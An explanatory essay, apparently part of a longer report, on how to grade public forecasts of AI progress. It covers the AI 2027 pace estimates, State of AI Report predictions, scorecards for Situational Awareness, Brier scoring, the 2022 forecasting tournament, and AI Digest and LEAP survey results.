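For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI reached it in October, after six months. Its pace was 2 ÷ 6, or about 33 percent, of the scenario's. Counting to the end of June would raise that to 50 percent, so a few weeks make a large difference over such a short period.

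For a benchmark, the grader can compare gains instead of times. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rises from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, a gain of 13 points. The best actual score was 74.5 percent, a gain of 2.5 points, or about 19 percent of the predicted pace. Flawed tests may explain some of this shortfall. OpenAI later found that they affect at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so 85 percent was close to the most a model could score without memorising answers or getting lucky.

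Other measures did better. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion in the scenario. The grade for METR's time horizon at 80 percent success depends heavily on which forecast is used. The horizon grew at 104 percent of the pace of a central run of the model behind *AI 2027*, but at only 66 percent of the pace of the group's published curve, which contained an error. The published curve is the one to grade, because it's the forecast that readers saw. The corrected figure is useful for judging whether the model's reasoning was sound.

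A grade can also change because the starting point was wrong. The AI Futures Project found that AI's boost to research speed lagged behind the scenario's forecast, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of the boost at the start of 2025.

Overall, the group put progress in 2025 at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. That figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, where growth was mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. The group preferred to average within each category first and then across categories, which gives 58 to 66 percent.

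An invented example shows why this matters so much. Suppose that seven predictions about computing have a pace of 100 percent, and eight others, two in each of four categories, have a pace of 50 percent:

- Counting every prediction equally: (7 × 100 + 8 × 50) ÷ 15 = 73 percent
- Counting every category equally: (100 + 4 × 50) ÷ 5 = 60 percent

The AI Futures Project argued that computing power deserves less weight because the main uncertainty is how capable a given amount of it will make AI systems. This is a good reason, and the lower weight made the group's own scenario look less accurate. Announcing the weights in April 2025 would have been better still.

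The pace matters because people use it to move the scenario's later dates. *AI 2027* places the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence between the start and the end of 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those numbers by the pace gives new dates:

| Pace | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the scenario) | January 2027 | December 2027 |
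| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |

The choice of weights alone therefore moves the projected date of superintelligence by almost a year. The AI Futures Project expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly, so its own forecast was later than the last row, from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The method also assumes that a scenario that was too fast in its first nine months will stay too fast by the same ratio, which is a short record to extrapolate from.

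Pace works well for quantities that rise steadily but badly for descriptions in words, most of which the group judged to be on schedule. One reader gave a lower mark to the statement that companies would update their models "frequently", because nobody had defined the word. The group also admitted that some statements were already true when it published them, and a scorecard should leave those out.

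### Hits, partials and misses

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, uses a simpler method. Each edition ends with around ten predictions for the next twelve months, which the editors grade as hits, partials or misses in the following edition. A partial got the direction right but failed a condition, for example by predicting the right trend but naming the wrong company. The editors don't reword predictions after publication, and they give a reason for each verdict.

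The editors counted 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses among 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025. The hit rate is 33 ÷ 69, or 48 percent, if partials get no credit, (33 + 6.5) ÷ 69, or 57 percent, if they get half credit, and 67 percent if they count as hits. The treatment of partials matters even more for the 2025 predictions alone, which produced two hits, five partials and three misses. Their hit rate is 20 percent without credit for partials and 45 percent with half credit. The editors grade their own predictions and advise readers to treat the partials "with appropriate suspicion".

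Splitting a prediction into separate claims would eliminate most "partly true" grades. For example, "Apple will lead in AI that runs on phones" claims that AI will run on phones and that Apple will lead in it. A grader can mark the first claim true and the second false.

Most of the report's misses were errors of timing. In 2018 the editors predicted that access to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China within a year. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. In 2023 they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. This was also a miss after a year, but came true later. Both predictions would be "late" on the five-verdict scale, but under the report's rules they count the same as a prediction that never came close. The forecast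 of OpenAI's valuation in *AI 2027* would have been treated the same way.

A hit rate also doesn't measure how difficult the predictions were. Someone who predicts each year that no large AI company will go bankrupt will probably have a better record than the State of AI Report, but the predictions won't be informative. The editors point out that they deliberately choose unlikely events, so a hit rate of 48 percent may be good. To judge it, readers would need the probability of each event beforehand, which scores for probabilistic forecasts use.

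An accuracy score based on only a few predictions deserves little weight. In an analysis of the predictions up to 2024, the report's accuracy was 75 percent on industry and 38 percent on investment. But there were only four investment predictions, and changing one miss to a hit would raise the investment score to 63 percent.

### When graders disagree about breadth

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, an essay from June 2024, predicts AGI by 2027, trillion-dollar computing clusters and an AI race between the US and China. At least two people published scorecards for it in 2026, and each picked a different claim as its clearest failure.

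One mid-year scorecard marked three predictions as on track, one as wrong, and four as open or too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade and leave American companies with a lasting advantage. The grader estimated that the best open models were by then three to six months behind the leading private ones. The narrow reading of the prediction, that the very best models would stay private, had come true. But the grader chose the broad reading because the essay's policy advice, to guard the details of AI models like state secrets, makes little sense if others can catch up within months.

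A commenter disagreed and argued that open models were still far behind and that investors clearly believed private companies had an advantage. The grader accepted that "open models will fade" and "private companies will have a lasting advantage" are separate claims, and that someone could think the first was wrong and the second was still undecided. Grading them separately from the start would have avoided most of the argument.

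The other scorecard, from March, instead listed AI revenue as the clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had expected sales of $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the highest available estimate was $60 billion. A reader objected that this was less than a factor of two away with three months to go, and the grader agreed that the mark had been harsh. The grader should have marked the claim "open" in March. By the third quarter, Anthropic alone had annualized sales of about $67 billion, and OpenAI had already reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025. The prediction was at most slightly late if it covers the whole industry, but on Anthropic's figures it was still unmet in the third quarter if it means a single company.

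The two scorecards are also less independent than they look, because Claude did much of the research and drafting for both and may have made the same mistakes in each. Claude's developer also has a stake in how fast people think AI is advancing. Google's Gemini checked the March scorecard in two rounds, but a second human grader with access to the original essay would be a better check.

Other graders should state in advance what would change each verdict, as the mid-2026 scorecard does. Its verdict on open models, for example, will go back to "open" if those models fall more than about 18 months behind for two generations in a row.

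## What scored forecasts show about accuracy

A grader who marks forecasts of an event "false" gives the same grade to a forecaster who said it had a 51 percent chance and one who said 99 percent. If both stated their probabilities, the grader can instead score how close each probability was to the outcome.

### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score. The grader writes 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, subtracts the forecast probability and squares the result. An 80 percent forecast scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a 50 percent forecast always scores 0.25. Aidan McLau, who gave a 60 percent chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, scored 0.36 when none did.

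*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains that the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters do best by stating what they really believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70 percent likely can expect a score of 0.21 by answering 70 percent (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49), but a worse 0.30 by answering 100 percent.

Scores are comparable only when people answered the same questions, because everyone does well on easy ones. Differences in scores can also be small. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that the general public scored 0.121 and superforecasters 0.096 on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test of human and AI forecasters.

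Calibration is a separate quality. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given an 80 percent chance happen about 80 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Suppose five out of ten events happen. One forecaster answers 50 percent to everything, which is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. Another answers 80 percent for five events, of which four happen, and 20 percent for the other five, of which one happens. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but gets a better score, 0.16, because they can tell likely events from unlikely ones, an ability forecasters call discrimination. When Metaculus compared AI programs with professional forecasters, the best program and the professionals were both well calibrated, but the professionals were more accurate because they discriminated better.

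### Forecasts without probabilities

Dario Amodei gave no probability when he predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code within six months, so he has no Brier score for it. An analyst could interpret "I think we'll be there" as a probability anywhere from 55 to 85 percent. If the prediction covers all code, and so counts as wrong, his score would be between 0.30 (slightly worse than a coin toss) and 0.72 (very bad), depending mostly on the number the analyst chose. The score also couldn't be compared with a LEAP score, because the LEAP panel never answered the same question.

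If a leader and a panel both named a date or a quantity, an analyst can still compare the direction and size of their errors. The analyst can also count each panel probability above 50 percent as a yes and compare hit rates, though this discards most of the information in the panel's answers.

Leaders who claim certainty can be easier to score than those who hedge. David Patterson said in 2025 that there was "zero chance" that AGI, which he defined as AI that can do all jobs, wouldn't arrive by the end of 2026. That is a 100 percent forecast, so if no such AI exists on 31 December 2026, he will get a score of 1, the worst possible.

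### The 2022 tournament

The largest scored comparison of experts and superforecasters on AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some of them about events decades away. The tournament rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

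The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group had assigned to the AI results that actually occurred:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (contest mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
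| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Better language models raise scores on all of these tests, so the four results weren't independent. If they had been, the experts' figures would have implied a 1 in 500 chance of all four, and the superforecasters' figures about 1 in 32,000. The results are closer to one or two surprises than to four, but both groups clearly expected too little progress.

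Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 tonnes and the experts' was 600,000.

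The experts therefore expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which helped their accuracy on AI and hurt it on climate. This may partly explain why the groups were almost equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

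But individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that nothing will change and another that the current trend will continue. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't beat the rule that trends continue.

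### Other forecasts from before ChatGPT

Other scored forecasts from the same period show similar errors. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores through the forecasting company Hypermind. His *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) reports that the first year's results were far above what the forecasters had thought likely. He then added his own forecasts. According to Sarma and colleagues, his forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated, while Hypermind's superforecasters underestimated progress the most. The tournament also used MATH and MMLU, so these forecasts add little evidence.

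Katja Grace's surveys of AI researchers cover more kinds of task. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the researchers' median dates for 32 milestones, such as writing a school history essay. In the 2016 survey, the researchers were too optimistic about six milestones and too pessimistic about six others. In the 2022 survey, nine milestones arrived earlier than forecast and none later. Some had already happened before the survey, including AI's victory over top poker players in 2019.

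The nine-to-zero result exaggerates the bias. Alexander graded the forecasts in 2023, and the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no milestone could have been late yet. But the early grading doesn't explain the whole result. The judges ruled that ChatGPT, released three months after the survey ended, met five of the nine milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

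Alexander also found that the researchers tended to give the same number of years whenever they were asked. In the six years between the two surveys, the predicted date of the typical milestone moved three years later. People who always answer "about six years" will look accurate only if they are asked about six years before the event.

### AI Digest's survey for 2025

Forecasts made after ChatGPT's release were more accurate on benchmarks. The website AI Digest collected predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people, whom it recruited mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI reports that 73 percent claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was unusually bullish.

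| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software fixes | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
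| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The largest benchmark error was on Cybench. Many respondents had expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because those scores would draw scrutiny. The forecast was too high on SWE-bench Verified, but if OpenAI's later audit was right, flawed tests kept honest scores below about 84 percent. Epoch AI had doubted that flawed tests were holding scores down, because earlier analyses had put the benchmark's error rate at 5 to 10 percent.

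The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, and the outdated starting value explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8 times. Even tripling from the corrected $6.4 billion would give only $19.2 billion. Respondents overestimated the growth in public concern, which they expected to increase about fivefold.

AI Digest also asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The median forecasts were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models acting on their own, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50 percent each time, even though two of the three were above 50 percent. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's accuracy. A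 fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

Respondents could also give ranges that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the true value. For SWE-bench Verified, 87 percent of the ranges contained it, but for revenue only 58 percent did. Across all seven questions in the table, the share was about 77 percent (roughly 702 of 906 ranges). That is close to 80 percent, but it is weak evidence of good calibration because there were only seven true values, and one surprising value can make many ranges miss at once. If AI companies' revenue had only tripled, for example, the same forecasts would have looked better calibrated.

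AI Digest has repeated the exercise for 2026, as the AI Futures Project announced in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Final scores for those forecasts won't be available until the year ends.

### LEAP's first answers

LEAP is too new to have much of a record, but its panelists have already missed one benchmark forecast. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute will settle the 2026 question at 33 percent or higher.

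The panel's forecast was too low, but the size of the error is hard to interpret. LiveCodeBench Pro regularly changes its problems, so a model might score lower on the next set. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The forecast of 14 percent corresponds to about two problems, so the panel was off by about three. A model that solves 5 of 15 could have a true success rate of about 12 to 62 percent (a 95 percent interval), which includes the panel's forecast. The same reader noted that earlier models had together solved three of the problems, though none had solved more than one.

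Panelists in the survey behind *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also made near-term forecasts of METR's time horizon. A grader can score these forecasts only against a horizon METR has measured, not one extrapolated from earlier models.

The institute also asked its panelists when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) recounts the institute's July 2026 announcement that AI agents had probably matched superforecasters, meaning the two were statistically indistinguishable. The question of when AI will beat them therefore remains open. Interpretations of the panel's answers also differ. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects to describing superforecasters as "bullish" about AI's chances. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a stake in the result.

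### Jessica Taylor's list

Public predictions collected after the fact tend to be wrong in the opposite direction. In her yearly list, Jessica Taylor graded 11 predictions about 2025. Eight of them expected more progress than occurred:

- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any single human.
- A user of X expected the AI agent Manus to replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months.
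- Another expected a score of 75 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, where the best model reached about 37 percent.

Only Taylor's own prediction, that a certain kind of word puzzle would remain unsolved, clearly underestimated AI. Another prediction was partly right about training methods. The third, Gary Marcus's forecast that no AI would complete more than four of a set of difficult tasks, was correct.

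Taylor calls her list a convenience sample and warns of a selection effect, because people who make striking predictions about the next year are more likely to expect a lot from AI. Suppose 100 people expect too much and another 100 expect too little. If 40 of the first group and 5 of the second publish a prediction, 89 percent of the published predictions will be too high, even though the 200 people as a whole have no bias. The sampling rules for recording forecasts can correct for quotations that collectors overlook, but not for predictions that nobody published.

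Only McLau's prediction came with a probability, so the other grades depend on judgement. Taylor marked Amodei's forecast about code "false in the relevant sense" because she didn't think lines of code were a relevant measure. A commenter replied that lines are a natural way to count code, although he thought Amodei was probably wrong.

Some of the predictions she collected for 2026 may do better. Julian Schrittwieser expected AI to work on its own for an eight-hour day by mid-2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview met that standard by March at a 50 percent success rate, but not at 80 percent.

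### Do panels expect too little and public figures too much?

These results might suggest that panels underestimate progress on benchmarks while public figures overestimate real-world change. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has similarly observed that models are becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. Epoch AI thinks the AI Digest results largely support him, except perhaps on revenue.

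Here are the results so far, including two from *AI 2027*, whose authors were too fast overall:

| | Benchmarks and contests | Real-world change |
|---|---|---|
| Panels and surveys | Ten results: seven above the forecast, two close to it, one below | Revenue above the forecast, public concern below |
| Public predictions | Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench Verified both below the forecast | White-collar jobs replaced and AI's share of code below the forecast, OpenAI's revenue slightly above |

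The idea that forecasts tend to be too low works best for panels and benchmarks. If the ten results were independent and errors in either direction were equally likely, at least seven of the eight clear misses would be too low only 3.5 percent of the time. But the four results from the 2022 tournament came from the same burst of progress in language models, and the later ones also share causes, such as models that reason step by step before answering. If the results reflect only three independent surprises, the forecasts would be too low in all three 12.5 percent of the time by chance.

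The evidence on real-world change is thinner and mixed. Revenue was higher than the AI Digest respondents and *AI 2027* predicted. Public predictions about real-world change were too high, but so were those about benchmarks, so the errors don't seem specific to real-world change. Selection explains them at least as well, since people tend to notice and collect bold predictions on any subject. The State of AI Report's record doesn't settle which explanation is right, because its editors deliberately choose unlikely events.

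In a proper test, company leaders and LEAP panelists would answer the same questions, half about benchmarks and half about effects such as revenue and employment. Everyone would have to give a probability for every question.

### How much weight a record deserves

Past accuracy is a good reason to give someone's forecasts more weight on similar questions with similar deadlines. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. That is a large advantage, but a result at 300 days is weak evidence about forecasts for 2050. Sarma and colleagues call using track records on long-range questions an open problem, and recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away.

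So far, short-term forecasting records don't favour either side of the argument about AI's future. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various long-term catastrophes were. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 forecast benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later. Accurate short-term forecasters hold a wide range of long-term views. Nobody knows yet which of those views are right, so these results don't show whether accurate short-term forecasters are also better at long-term forecasts.

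Most records are also too short to rank people. On ForecastBench, the public and superforecasters differ by 0.025 in average Brier score. If two forecasters differed by that much, and the difference between their scores had a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, they would need to answer about 144 independent questions before the gap was twice its standard error. Scored AI forecasts cover far fewer independent outcomes.

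The tournament's forecasts for 2030 show how much weighting can change an answer. Superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9 percent. With equal weights, the combined forecast is 5 percent. On average, experts gave the four AI results about 2.5 times as much probability as superforecasters did (24.6 ÷ 9.7), so an analyst who counts those results as a single surprise would weight the experts 2.5 to 1. An analyst who counts them as four independent surprises would multiply the four ratios and weight the experts about 65 to 1.

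| Weight on experts | Combined forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|
| Equal to superforecasters | 5.0% |
| 2.5 to 1 | 6.7% |
| 65 to 1 | 8.9% |

A moderate weight is easier to defend, and for this question the choice of weight matters less than the gap between the two groups. The same experts did worse than superforecasters on the two climate technologies, so their forecasts should get extra weight only on AI.

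Correcting a whole group's past bias is riskier than adjusting weights. An analyst who had learned from the 2022 tournament to raise every benchmark forecast would have improved the AI Digest forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld but worsened those for SWE-bench Verified. An individual's strong record can also mislead. Ajeya Cotra came third of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey, and her time-horizon forecast for 2026 was above the long-run trend. Within weeks, though, she published *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, which explains why her software forecasts looked too low.

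For questions about 2040 or 2050, a short track record justifies at most a small difference in how much weight each forecaster gets, and the median of many forecasters is safer than the view of whoever did best last year. The next group of tournament questions will settle in 2030, when the institute can check whether the people who were most accurate up to 2025 were also the most accurate at forecasting eight years ahead.
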